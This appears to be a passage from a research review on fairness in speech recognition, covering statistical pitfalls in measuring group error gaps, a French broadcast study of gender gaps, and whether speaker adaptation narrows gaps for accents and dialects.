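Even a modest imbalance in how often a factor affects each group can create a false gap. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated 5,000 utterances for each of two groups that a recogniser served equally well. A separate factor, which could stand for background noise, raised errors by about 11% wherever it was present. When it affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's, an ordinary comparison found a significant gap in 83.3% of 1,000 simulations, where 5% would be expected by chance. When the shares were 60% and 40%, it found one in 12.1%. Including the factor in a regression brought the rate back to about 5%, but a regression can include only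 factors that someone has recorded.

### When matching removes a gap

Published studies disagree about which groups speech recognisers serve worse. Some find more errors for women, some for men, and others find both, depending on the subgroup. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, suspected that differences in method explain much of the disagreement. They tested three recognisers, including Whisper medium, on Fair-Speech, which contains 56 hours of voice commands from 593 paid speakers. The speakers reported their own gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background.

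In the raw Fair-Speech results, men had about twice the WER of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than every other age group. The age result was suspicious because voices change little in middle age. Herron and colleagues then compared only groups that shared all the other recorded traits, and the overall differences by age and gender disappeared. With all three recognisers, Black speakers still had a higher WER than average and White speakers a lower one. The men in Fair-Speech were far more likely than the women to be African American, which probably accounts for much of the apparent gender gap.

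Matching on so many traits divides 593 people into small groups, so the analysis could have missed a real gap. Women did much worse than men in some comparisons and much better in others. Herron and colleagues also removed speakers whose WER was more than three standard deviations from the mean. That makes sense for describing typical members of a group, but a study of adaptation should keep these speakers, since they may have the most to gain.

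None of these recognisers adapted to the speaker, so the study does not test adaptation. It does show that the make-up of a test set can produce an apparent gap of 100%. A method that closed such a gap would not have compensated for speakers' under-representation in the training data.

### How many speakers are enough?

A test set may have thousands of utterances from only a few dozen people. Utterances from one person share an accent, a microphone and a way of speaking, so they are not independent evidence about a group. In another simulation with no true gap, Liu and colleagues gave each group 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances and made some speakers harder to recognise than others. Treating the utterances as independent produced a significant gap in 42.6% of simulations. A model with a separate effect for each speaker produced one in 5.2%.

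The same problem appeared in real recordings. On two standard sets of audiobook speech, with 40 and 33 speakers, men's WER by the utterance-based method was 14% lower than women's on one set and 34% higher on the other, and both differences were significant. Neither difference was significant once the model took account of speakers.

Herron and colleagues recommend averaging over each person's utterances before averaging over the group. Otherwise a presenter who speaks for twelve minutes counts 120 times as much as a passer-by who speaks for six seconds. (The passer-by's own WER is then very uncertain, because one wrong word in about 17 changes it by 6 points.) They also give a formula for the number of speakers needed per group:

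n = 2·(z_α + z_β)²·σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the two z values add up to about 2.8. Detecting a gap of 10 points when the standard deviation is 15 points then requires 2 · 2.8² · 15² / 10² ≈ 35 speakers per group. Recording more speech from the same people makes the estimate of each person's WER more precise, but it does not reduce the differences between them.

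The same formula applies to each speaker's *gain* from adaptation. In the worked example, equal relative improvements lowered A's WER by 3 points and B's by 2, so δ is 1. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting this difference would take about 141 speakers per group. Detecting that the gap had grown from 10 points to 10.5 would take about 565. Several of the adaptation experiments described earlier tested four, seven or sixteen people in total.

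The Cambridge team's 1996 results meet the stricter test because the ratio of non-native to native WER fell from 1.25 to 1.11, but the recordings contained too little non-native speech for the result to be conclusive.

Researchers must also test the difference in gains between groups directly. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes the error of finding a significant effect in one group but not in another and concluding that the effects differ. For example, adaptation might lower WER by 2 points in a large group, with a margin of error of 1 point, and by 3 points in a small group, with a margin of 4. Only the large group's gain is significant, even though the small group's estimated gain is bigger. The data do not show that the two gains differ.

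One suitable method is the blockwise bootstrap, which *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) applies to speech recognition. With speakers as the blocks, the researcher draws speakers at random from each group, allowing repeats, and includes the results for all of each speaker's utterances, both with and without adaptation. Calculating D for many such samples shows how much it depends on which speakers were in the test.

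### Training the same system again

Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that controls random choices such as the order of the examples, can produce models that differ in how accurately they recognize each group's speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured this effect in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* by fine-tuning Granite-Speech-2B, a speech language model, on 460 hours of audiobooks with six different seeds. For comparison, they also varied, over a 2.7-fold range, how much the system compressed the sound before passing it to the language model.

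On audiobooks kept out of training, the six models' WERs differed by at most 0.04 points, so an ordinary check would not have revealed a problem. On Common Voice they differed by up to 8.57 points. The WER for Black speakers in Fair-Speech varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual margin of error, calculated from the utterances of a single run, was 1.76 points wide. A larger test set would not solve this. Expanding the set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances narrowed the margin of error for the ratio between accents by a factor of nine but left the variation between seeds almost unchanged.

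Ginjala and colleagues' main measure was the gap between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups divided by the overall WER. In a smaller experiment that crossed three seeds with three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression for 8.3%. However, compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. Training on 960 hours of more varied audiobooks also made the seed much less important relative to compression.

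They calculate from the variation between seeds that two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 on this measure for the difference to exceed what seeds alone produce. If the two groups in the worked example supply equal numbers of words, their gap starts at 10/25 = 0.40. The gap would have to shrink from 10 points to below 2 for the change to exceed 0.30. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold comes from six runs of one English model and a different set of groups.

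How much the random seed matters depends on the adaptation method. A developer can switch LHUC on and off in a single trained model, so a seed that disadvantages one group affects both transcriptions, and its effect partly cancels in the comparison. Speaker adaptive training produces a separate model, so comparing it with an ordinary one involves the full variation between training runs. With either method, the gain may depend on the starting model, so the comparison needs repeating with several seeds.

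A handful of repetitions may still be too few. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) trained recognisers for Garhwali, a language of northern India, with five seeds each, and differences between training methods that appeared with one seed did not hold up across all five. Even a method that won with every seed could not have reached the usual 5% threshold in a test that compared the methods seed by seed, because if two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons by chance about 6% of the time.

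## What did the French broadcast study find about women's speech?

In 2019, Garnerin and colleagues tested a speaker-adapted recogniser on about 70 hours of French radio and television. It made more errors on women than on men overall, but there was no clear difference among people who spoke often. They suggested that adaptation had closed the gap only for these frequent speakers. The recogniser was a hybrid system trained on far less data than current models. Their explanation bears directly on whether adaptation can make up for missing training data, but nobody seems to have tested it since.

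### Who speaks on French radio and television

The recordings came from four evaluation campaigns for French speech recognition (ESTER1, ESTER2, ETAPE and REPERE) and from programmes broadcast between 1998 and 2013. The training set contained just under 100 hours of speech, mostly news, from 2,506 speakers. Women were 33% of the speakers but supplied only 23% of the speech, because they spoke for an average of 1.6 minutes each, compared with 2.8 for men.

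Garnerin and colleagues also sorted the speakers by their prominence in a programme. An Anchor has more than 1% of both the programme's speaking turns and its speaking time. A Punctual speaker (from the French for "occasional") has less than 1% of each. A few people pass only one threshold and belong to neither group.

| Role in the training data | Women | Men | Average speech per woman | Average speech per man |
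|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 28 | 63 | 15.9 minutes | 25.2 minutes |
| Occasional speakers | 783 | 1,510 | 57 seconds | 88 seconds |

Anchors, who presented the programmes, were under 4% of the speakers but produced more than a third of the speech. Women made up a slightly smaller share of anchors than of occasional speakers, and female anchors had much less airtime than male anchors.

Other French collections show a similar imbalance. The broadcasting regulator's report for 2017, which Garnerin and colleagues cite, found that women were 40% of the people speaking on air, but only 29% in the busiest evening hours. *Overlapped speech and gender detection with WavLM pre-trained features* (2022) reports that women account for 27.3% of speaking time in ALLIES, a 307-hour collection that extends the earlier evaluation campaigns.

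In the largest recent measurement, *Gender Representation in TV and Radio*, Doukhan, Dodson and colleagues (2024) used software to classify voices as male or female in 31,787 hours of French broadcasts from 2023. Women accounted for 33.6% of the speech in television programmes and 43.3% in the advertisements that interrupted them. Their share was 42.1% on public television, 28.3% on private radio and 11.4% in televised sport. Women's share of speech is probably higher now than in the older recordings, though the collections contain different mixes of programmes.

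In 2023, the channels reported that women were 42.6% of the people who spoke in the studio on television news, but women's share of the speech was 37.1%. The share of speech matters more for training data because recognisers are trained on hours of speech.

### The error rates

The test set contained 1,268 speakers from twelve programmes. Five programmes supplied 56 hours of mainly prepared speech, such as news reports. The other seven supplied 14 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from debates and entertainment shows. The recogniser was trained only on prepared speech, so it had difficulty with the spontaneous programmes regardless of who was speaking.

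Garnerin and colleagues built the system with Kaldi. It used speaker adaptive training and estimated an fMLLR transform for each speaker during both training and recognition. Its language model was trained on 3.3 billion words of French text. They calculated the WER for each speaker in each episode, then compared averages and medians.

| Group | Women, mean WER | Men, mean WER | Women, median | Men, median | p |
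|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42.9% | 34.3% | 29% | 25% | below 0.001 |
| Occasional speakers | 49.0% | 38.6% | 39% | 29% | below 0.001 |
| Anchors | not published | not published | 21% | 21% | 0.173 |
| Spontaneous speech | 61.3% | 46.5% | 61% | 37% | below 0.001 |
| Prepared speech | not published | not published | 18% | 21% | 0.005 |

The last column gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the recogniser did equally well on both sexes.

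The mean error rates count every appearance equally, whether it lasts six seconds or twelve minutes, so 42.9% is not the share of women's words that the recogniser got wrong. A few very short or noisy appearances with extreme error rates can also pull a mean far above the median. For the whole test set, women's mean was 8.6 percentage points higher than men's, but their median was only 4 points higher.

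In relative terms, women's mean WER was 25% higher than men's. (Garnerin and colleagues write 24%, but their published means give 25%.) The relative gap was 27% among occasional speakers and 32% in spontaneous speech. Women had a lower average WER than men on *La Place du Village* but a higher one on *Le Masque et la Plume*, though both programmes count as spontaneous speech. Garnerin and colleagues took this reversal as a sign that other factors were confounded with gender.

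### The case for adaptation as the cause

The study's hypothesis is that women's voices fit the model less well before adaptation because its training data contained more than three times as much speech from men as from women. A presenter who speaks often would give the system enough speech to correct this. A woman who speaks only occasionally would give it much less, so the recogniser would perform almost as if it had not adapted to her, and would make more errors than it does for a man who also speaks occasionally. Since nearly 93% of the people in the training data were occasional speakers, a gap among such people would also show up in the overall average.

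Garnerin and colleagues reason similarly about the type of speech. When a woman reads the news, only her voice differs from most of the training data, and adaptation may be enough to correct for the difference. In a debate, her way of speaking differs too, and adaptation may not be able to correct for both.

This is a plausible account, and it fits what earlier experiments found about short samples. But the study has no unadapted system to compare with, so it cannot show what adaptation did for anyone. Garnerin and colleagues say themselves that confirming the hypothesis would take another run of the analysis without speaker-adapted features. The two main explanations predict different results for the Anchors:

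| Explanation | Anchors without adaptation | Occasional speakers without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation closed the gap | Women do worse than men | Women do worse than men |
| Anchors' speech is easy for other reasons | Women and men still do about equally well | Women do worse than men |

A fair comparison needs a second recogniser trained on unadapted features of the same recordings. Switching off the transforms in the existing system would not be fair because its network was trained on adapted features and might do badly without them, as in the TED experiment by Swietojanski and colleagues. The loss of accuracy could easily differ between women and men.

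Searches up to December 2026 found no published run of this kind. They also did not find Garnerin's later doctoral thesis, which may contain one.

In *Pratiques d'évaluation en ASR et biais de performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2020) say their 2019 study showed that women's low presence in media recordings led to a gender gap in accuracy. The 2019 data cannot support so strong a claim, and they report no new experiment on broadcasts. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) are more cautious in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, where they acknowledge that a speaker's role, meaning an ability to speak professionally, could explain some of the variation. They also switched to an end-to-end recogniser and to audiobooks, where they could control how much of the training speech came from women.

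### What else separates a presenter from a passer-by

Anchors provide more speech than occasional speakers, and Garnerin and colleagues describe them as mostly professionals with a clear delivery and a prepared text. They probably also have better microphones. If speech like this is easy enough to transcribe, a recogniser may transcribe women and men equally well without adapting to either.

The results for prepared speech also suggest that a shortage of adaptation data was not the main problem. If it had been, occasional women should have done worse than occasional men in news programmes as well as in debates. For all roles together, women's median error rate on prepared speech was three points lower than men's, though Garnerin and colleagues do not report occasional speakers separately for the two kinds of programme.

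That difference is non-significant at the study's threshold of 0.001, but at the more usual thresholds of 0.05 or 0.01 it would have been a significant advantage for women. If the underlying model favoured men, adaptation could in principle bring women up to men's level, but it is harder to see why it would put them ahead. It seems more likely that the women in these programmes were easier to transcribe for some other reason, perhaps because more of them were speaking from a studio.

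None of the p values is very reliable, though, because the same presenter can contribute a separate WER for each episode and the test treats these as independent.

The role labels are also a poor measure of how much speech the system had for adaptation. The 1% rule appears to apply to all episodes of a programme together, since only 95 of the 2,506 training speakers count as Anchors. One percent is about 14.5 minutes for the news programme *RFI Infos*, which has over 24 hours of test recordings, but only 34 seconds for *TVME Infos*, which has 57 minutes. An "occasional" reporter on *RFI Infos* could therefore have supplied ten minutes of speech, and an "Anchor" on *TVME Infos* only forty seconds.

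Garnerin and colleagues write that less adaptation data was available for women, but they publish speaking times by gender only for the training set. The system estimated the transforms from the test speakers' speech. If the test set resembled the training set, women who spoke only occasionally would have supplied an average of 57 seconds each. That is well above Kaldi's default minimum of five seconds, and above the 30 seconds at which fMLLR began to help on TED talks. Many of these women could still have fallen below these levels, because the average could include many very short appearances.

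Another problem is that *RFI Infos* supplied 1 hour 49 minutes of the training set and about a third of the test set. If the same presenters appear in both, this would help Anchors more than people who were on air once. The effect was probably small, since the programme accounts for less than 2% of the training speech.

The size of the effect that adaptation would need is a further reason for doubt. Suppose that, without adaptation, female Anchors would have had 27% more errors than male ones, which is the gap among occasional speakers. If adaptation removed 8.2% of the men's errors, the average for two-pass systems in the meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues, it would have to remove r of the women's, where

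1.27 · (1 − r) = 1 − 0.082

This gives r ≈ 0.28, more than three times the average. Reductions that large happen when the mismatch is severe, as with the telephone speech in the Cambridge experiment on business programmes. Here, though, the training data included more than 22 hours of women's speech, so the mismatch should have been less severe. Adaptation may well have narrowed the gap among Anchors, but it probably did not close a gap of this size on its own.

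The system probably used the speaker labels that came with the recordings. If so, diarization errors did not affect the results, though a newsroom without such labels could see a larger gap.

Solange Rossato, a co-author of the 2019 study, also worked on the 2026 analysis by Herron and colleagues. In that analysis, a large apparent gap against men vanished once the researchers matched speakers on other traits. Herron and colleagues recommend checking whether groups of speakers differ in recording quality and in the difficulty of what they say. They also cite an earlier study of voice commands in which some age and gender differences disappeared after the researchers controlled for other traits. No one has checked the French results in this way. A difference in background noise or overlapping speech between women's and men's appearances could account for some of the gap in the spontaneous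 programmes, where the gap is largest.

### Earlier recognisers that did better on women

A male-dominated broadcast archive does not always lead to more errors on women's speech. *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005) compared recognition of women and men in prepared broadcast speech and spontaneous telephone speech, in both French and American English. Women had a lower WER in every comparison, by 0.7% to 7% depending on the language and kind of speech.

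To look for a cause, Adda-Decker and Lamel examined pronunciations in 4,000 hours of training speech. Women used standard pronunciations more consistently. Men produced more filled pauses, such as "um", and repeated themselves more. According to Garnerin and colleagues, Adda-Decker and Lamel also suggested in their 2005 paper that broadcasts contained more men who were not professional speakers and so spoke with less preparation.

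Despite their different headline results, the two studies agree on prepared French broadcasts, where women had the lower error rate in 2005 and the lower median in 2019. They conflict on spontaneous speech, but the material they used for it was very different. In a telephone conversation, both people usually speak a fair amount. In a debate or an entertainment show, some people say only a sentence or two, perhaps while somebody else is talking. The adaptation hypothesis therefore predicts a smaller gap on the telephone, but so does an explanation based on interruptions and noise.

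The 2005 findings also make equal error rates harder to interpret. If women speak more clearly on average, that could offset a model's poorer fit to their voices. The equal medians among Anchors might then result from these two effects cancelling out, without any contribution from adaptation. Comparing the same speakers with and without adaptation would avoid this problem.

### Gender gaps in recent recognisers

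Comparable figures for current speech recognisers on French broadcasts are hard to find. The closest measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of English, and their results conflict on whether recognition is worse for women or men.

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) measured a WER of 11.69% for women and 9.07% for men with Whisper small. They then trained the model on sets that ranged from no women to only women. The gap was smallest, at 0.06 points, when the set contained no women, although neither sex had its best WER in that condition. It was 1.47 points with 10% women and 1.89 with only women, so the gap did not simply follow women's share of the training speech.

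Alonzo-Canul, Lecouteux and Portet (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Vers l'apprentissage de modèles auto-supervisés de reconnaissance automatique de la parole*. They trained a recogniser without speaker adaptation on more than a million short recordings from the English part of Common Voice. Women supplied about 20% of these and men 49%, with most of the rest unlabelled, yet the WER was 19.5% for women and 21.3% for men. This shows that the better-represented sex can have the higher error rate, but it does not prove that the imbalance was harmless, because the volunteers' accents and microphones may have favoured the women.

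In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) tested several pretrained models, including one trained only on French. They attached a very simple recogniser to each layer and compared its errors on different groups among 1,038 people giving voice commands. Children and non-native speakers had the highest relative error rates, while the difference between women and men was negligible. Fine-tuning the models to transcribe speech improved overall accuracy but hardly changed the gaps between groups. The fine-tuning used many people's speech, so the study does not show what adapting to one person would do.

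The amount of French speech available for training has also grown. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023) describes a French pretraining set with 5,383 hours of speech from men, 2,410 from women and 6,756 from people whose gender is not recorded. *Pantagruel* (2026) uses 100,000 hours from the archives of French radio and television, about 75% of it speech. Women's share of that speech may be no higher than before, but even if it were only a fifth, the training data would include about 15,000 hours of women's speech, compared with 22.5 hours in 2019.

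The balance of men's and women's speech in pretraining data can still matter. In *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*, Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues (2022) pretrained French models on speech from one sex or from both. Fine-tuned recognisers were less accurate overall when the pretraining speech came from only one sex. That imbalance is much more extreme than in any broadcast archive.

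Devauchelle, Doukhan and colleagues (2026), in *spINAch*, have now assembled a better test collection for French from radio and television archives, balancing speakers by gender and by age, from 20 to 95. Researchers could use it to avoid mistaking a difference in age for a difference between women and men, but they would still need to match speakers by role and by how spontaneously they spoke.

Running Whisper large-v3, which does not adapt to individual speakers, on the 2019 test set would also be an easy partial test of the 2019 hypothesis. Doukhan and colleagues used this model to transcribe their whole collection from 2023 but did not measure its WER for women and men. If it again showed no gender gap among Anchors but a large one among occasional speakers, per-speaker adaptation would not be needed to explain the pattern. A gap among Anchors would be harder to interpret, because Whisper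 also differs from the 2019 system in its training data and design.

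## Does adaptation narrow the gap for accents and dialects?

Adaptation lowers word error rate (WER) for most speakers with an accent, but the best recent experiment does not show that it narrows the gap between them and other speakers. Roll and colleagues gave Phi-4 Multimodal up to twelve transcribed recordings as examples, about 50 seconds of speech, before each recording it transcribed. Averaged over 36 speakers, WER fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, a relative reduction of 19.7%. Even with correct transcripts for every example, the gap between non-native speakers and a mostly American group grew slightly.

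### Twelve transcribed examples

The experiment used three collections of read English. Most speakers in CMU-Arctic are American, and some have German, Indian or other accents. In L2-Arctic, non-native speakers read sentences adapted from the CMU-Arctic set, so the two collections differ little in content. The speakers in the Hispanic-English Corpus are native Spanish speakers from Central and South America who live in the United States.

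| Group | WER, no examples | WER, 12 examples | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-Arctic, all (15 speakers) | 2.5% | 1.6% | −36% |
| US accent | 2.0% | 1.5% | −22% |
| German accent | 3.5% | 2.3% | −35% |
| Indian accent | 3.2% | 1.9% | −39% |
| L2-Arctic, all (14 speakers) | 6.5% | 6.2% | −5% |
| First language Hindi | 4.0% | 3.5% | −14% |
| First language Korean | 4.2% | 3.9% | −8% |
| First language Spanish | 6.5% | 5.9% | −9% |
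| First language Mandarin | 7.4% | 7.7% | +4% |
| First language Vietnamese | 11.3% | 10.7% | −5% |
| Hispanic-English Corpus (7 speakers) | 12.7% | 9.3% | −27% |

With adaptation, the gap in error rate between L2-Arctic and CMU-Arctic grew from 4.0 points to 4.6, and the ratio from 2.6 to 3.9. Error rates fell by an average of 0.9 points per speaker in CMU-Arctic and 0.35 in L2-Arctic, but the margin of error on that difference is about as large as the difference itself. The widening in points could therefore be due to chance, but there is no sign here that the gap narrowed.

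Roll and colleagues write that the gains help narrow the gap with US English. That is true within CMU-Arctic, where the Indian speakers' gap with the US speakers fell from 1.2 points to 0.4 and the German speakers' gap from 1.5 to 0.8. The model already recognized these speakers well, with error rates below 4%. The non-native speakers in L2-Arctic mostly started with higher error rates and gained less. One possible reason is that a foreign accent is often irregular, so a few examples are less useful for predicting how the person will pronounce the next sentence.

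More than half of the total improvement across the Hispanic-English Corpus's 36 speakers comes from one speaker, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. Without this speaker, adaptation lowers the corpus's average WER only from 4.2% to 4.0%, and the gap with CMU-Arctic widens from 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points instead of shrinking. The average relative reduction for the other 35 speakers is about 13%.

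Giving the model one example instead of none raised WER from 6.5% to 10.5% for the non-native speakers in L2-Arctic and from 11.3% to 17.2% for Vietnamese speakers, but lowered it slightly for US speakers. The gap between the two collections nearly doubled, to 7.8 points. Roll and colleagues suspect that the model uses the first example to identify the task. Putting a label in front of each example transcript in the prompt lowered WER in L2-Arctic by up to 0.9 points, more than the 0.3 points gained from twelve examples.

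Roll and colleagues also compared examples from the same speaker with examples from someone else who had the same accent:

| Number of examples | WER, same speaker | WER, another speaker with the accent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 4–6 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 7–9 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 10–12 | 4.5% | 4.3% |

They interpret this as the model adjusting first to the voice and then to the accent. That may be right, but the result in the middle row is unreliable. The Korean speakers' WER rose from 4.5% with three examples to about 15% with four and five, then fell to 4.3% with six. If jumps like these happened mainly with another speaker's examples, they could account for much of the 1.1-point advantage. With seven or more examples, it made little difference whose voice was in them.

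### Heavier accents and larger changes to the model

The L2-Arctic speakers are fairly easy for a current model to transcribe. In *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied much stronger accents on an older hybrid system. They trained it on 1,000 hours of standard Mandarin from 3,000 people and tested it on ten speakers from Hubei province, each of whom recorded about half an hour. Although the system already received an i-vector with every frame, its character error rate (WER computed over Chinese characters) ranged from 3.0% for one speaker to 56.6% for another.

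Wang, Zhang and colleagues then adapted the network to each speaker with 5 to 300 utterances, apparently using correct transcripts. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty helped all ten speakers. The one who started with a 56.6% error rate improved most, partly because a speaker who starts at 3% cannot improve by more than three points. They sorted the speakers into slight, medium and heavy accents by their error rates before adaptation, so "heavy accent" here means "badly recognised", and some of the heavy group's improvement could be regression towards the mean.

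They do not claim that the heavy accents caught up. Before adaptation, error rates averaged 6.0% for the slight group, 17.9% for the medium group and 41.3% for the heavy group. The heavy group would have had to lose 85% of its errors to match even the slight group's rate before adaptation.

The study shows more clearly that the best method depended on the strength of the accent. For slight accents, LHUC was the most reliable method, and fine-tuning was unstable. For heavy accents, fine-tuning with the penalty was clearly best, and even fine-tuning without it beat LHUC. A linear transform of the input features, similar in form to fMLLR, did worst for heavy accents. The i-vector may already have provided some of the same correction as the transform, but the ranking fits the idea that a strong accent is more than a uniform shift.

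Five utterances, or about 20 seconds of speech, were enough for fine-tuning with the penalty to lower the average error rate, although an earlier study had found such small samples harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the mismatch, since even a rough correction improves a starting model that is very wrong.

### Adapting without the speaker's transcript

Test-time adaptation needs only the recording, so it is closer to what a broadcaster could use. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* compared several such methods on L2-Arctic with the smallest Whisper model. The table shows SUTA, which reduces entropy, and the paper's own method, which rewards transcripts that match the audio.

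| First language | No adaptation | SUTA | Reward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| Hindi | 14.6% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Mandarin | 28.0% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Arabic | 32.7% | 35.9% | 22.9% |
| Spanish | 42.6% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| Vietnamese | 61.2% | 62.8% | 53.8% |

SUTA widened the gap between the highest and lowest error rates from 47.8 points to 49.2. The reward method narrowed it to 40.1, nearly all through better recognition of the Vietnamese speakers. This is the most encouraging unsupervised result for accents, but the comparison includes no native speakers, and larger Whisper models start from much lower error rates.

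SUTA struggles with Arabic and Vietnamese speakers, probably because the model learns from its own output, which can reinforce its errors. In a separate test on noisy audiobooks, SUTA raised WER from 83.6% to 122.4% on the 100 recordings where Whisper was most confident.

Another approach treats an accent as a direction inside the network. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, worked with Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model whose encoder has 32 layers. For each accent, they took recordings of the same sentences by accented and standard speakers and computed the average internal values of each group at a given layer. The difference between the two averages is a vector d, and during transcription they add it to the values h of the accented speaker:

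h' = h + α · d / ‖d‖

The constant α sets the strength of the shift. The shift is like b in fMLLR, but it is applied inside the network and comes from other people with the same accent. A new speaker needs only an accent label, with no transcript or adaptation data. Shifting the middle encoder layers, 15 to 19, worked best, and shifting the last layer ruined recognition.

Sun and colleagues report that WER fell from 26.7% to 6.8% for Scottish speakers, from 37.3% to 3.5% for Canadians, and from 18.1% to 10.1% for native speakers of Arabic. These reductions almost certainly overstate how much the method would help in practice. They chose half of the test utterances because the model had made errors on them, so the starting error rates are artificially high. They also tried 32 layers with four strengths each, and do not describe using separate recordings to choose among these 128 settings.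 The test included only a fifth of the speakers, or about one person for each non-native accent.

The Canadian result is also odd. If half of the utterances had no errors and the halves were similar in length, WER on the other half was about 75%. Canadian vowels do not usually cause that many errors in sentences read aloud. It looks more like the model broke down on some recordings, and steering may have prevented this without doing much about the accent. Sun and colleagues did not test steering on standard-accent speakers, so we cannot tell whether it narrowed the gap.

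If accent is a direction in the network, removing it might make all accents look alike. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tried this on a wav2vec 2.0 model with 100 Common Voice recordings for each of seven accents. The method halved the values along the eight directions in an early layer that best predicted a speaker's accent. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-recognised accents widened from 21.3 points to 21.7. WER rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, but barely changed for US speakers.

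Differences this small on 700 recordings could easily be noise. The result is better evidence that removal doesn't help than that it does harm. Parekh's explanation is that the directions that separate accents also separate speech sounds. In the two-sound example, one accent has its sounds at 10 and 20, and the other at 12 and 22. Halving all the values gives 5 and 10 for the first accent and 6 and 11 for the second. The accents are now one unit apart instead of two, but the sounds are only five apart instead of ten. Steering avoids this because it moves one accent towards the other without changing the distance between sounds.

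### What an acoustic adjustment can reach

A shared transform can compensate for an accent that shifts all sounds in a regular way. Fine-tuning can also compensate for a single shifted vowel, given enough examples of that vowel.

Merged sounds are a different matter. In some accents of the American South, "pin" and "pen" sound the same. Suppose the model has the two vowels at 10 and 20, and the speaker produces both at 15 with the same spread. Any transform gives

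x' = A · 15 + b

for both words. A larger network would not help, because the same input always gives the same output. Only the rest of the sentence shows whether the speaker wanted something to write with.

Context can greatly help a recogniser distinguish similar-sounding words. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) counted how often a recogniser confused such words with and without a language model. The language model cut these confusions from 1,006 to 277, a fall of 72%, while errors of all kinds on the same words fell by 35%. Speaker adaptation normally leaves the language model unchanged.

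Dialects also have their own words. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) examined the output of Whisper large-v3, without adaptation, word by word. The model got 86% of words right when the dialect and standard German used the same form, and 75% when they differed in pronunciation or word endings. When the dialect used a different word, 63% of the outputs were errors. Unfamiliar vocabulary was therefore a much larger problem for this model than unfamiliar pronunciation, and adapting to a speaker's voice does not teach a model new words.

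Grammar can matter even more than pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. They looked at two regular features of the dialect: dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". They tested five recognisers as released.

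In every system, WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher for utterances with a missing "is" or "are". That is roughly one extra error in an eight-word utterance, as we would expect if the recogniser wrote "she is happy" where the reference transcript had "she happy". The recogniser was less likely to get a word right when the speaker dropped a consonant from it, but dropped consonants added at most 3.2 points to the utterance's WER, and for four of the five systems this increase disappeared in stricter analyses.

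Two of the five were Kaldi systems that take an i-vector as input. The missing verb had its largest effect on one of them and its smallest on the other, so information about the voice evidently did not remove the problem. An acoustic transform has nothing to correct because there is no sound where the standard language would have a word.

However, the contrast between the two features may be exaggerated. Mojarad and Tang identified dropped consonants with an automatic aligner, which agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with another on 41%. Such unreliable labels tend to hide a real effect. Utterances without "is" or "are" may also contain other dialect features that nobody marked.

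There is good evidence that pronunciation matters too. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2020 audit of five commercial recognisers, in which WER was about twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers, and the gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases. They also cite a study of Newcastle English in which pronunciation caused most errors, ahead of local words and grammar. So acoustic adaptation could, in principle, reduce a large part of the gap.

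### Error rates for dialects before and after adaptation

Whether adaptation narrows the gap still matters for newer models. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) covers 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, and according to Mojarad and Tang's summary, the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents is not reliably shrinking.

No experiment seems to have tested recognition of both African American English and the standard variety with and without unsupervised adaptation to each speaker. The Cambridge team's small 1996 result for non-native speakers is still one of the few comparisons of this kind.

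*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports error rates before and after pooled adaptation. Google fine-tuned a recogniser on African American English speech that nobody had transcribed by hand. On the main test set, WER fell from 6.5% to 6.0% for African American English and stayed at 5.2% for mainstream American English. The gap therefore shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8, or from 25% of the mainstream rate to 15%. On a second test set, the gap fell only from 2.3 points to 2.0, and a third of that reduction came from slightly worse recognition of mainstream speakers.

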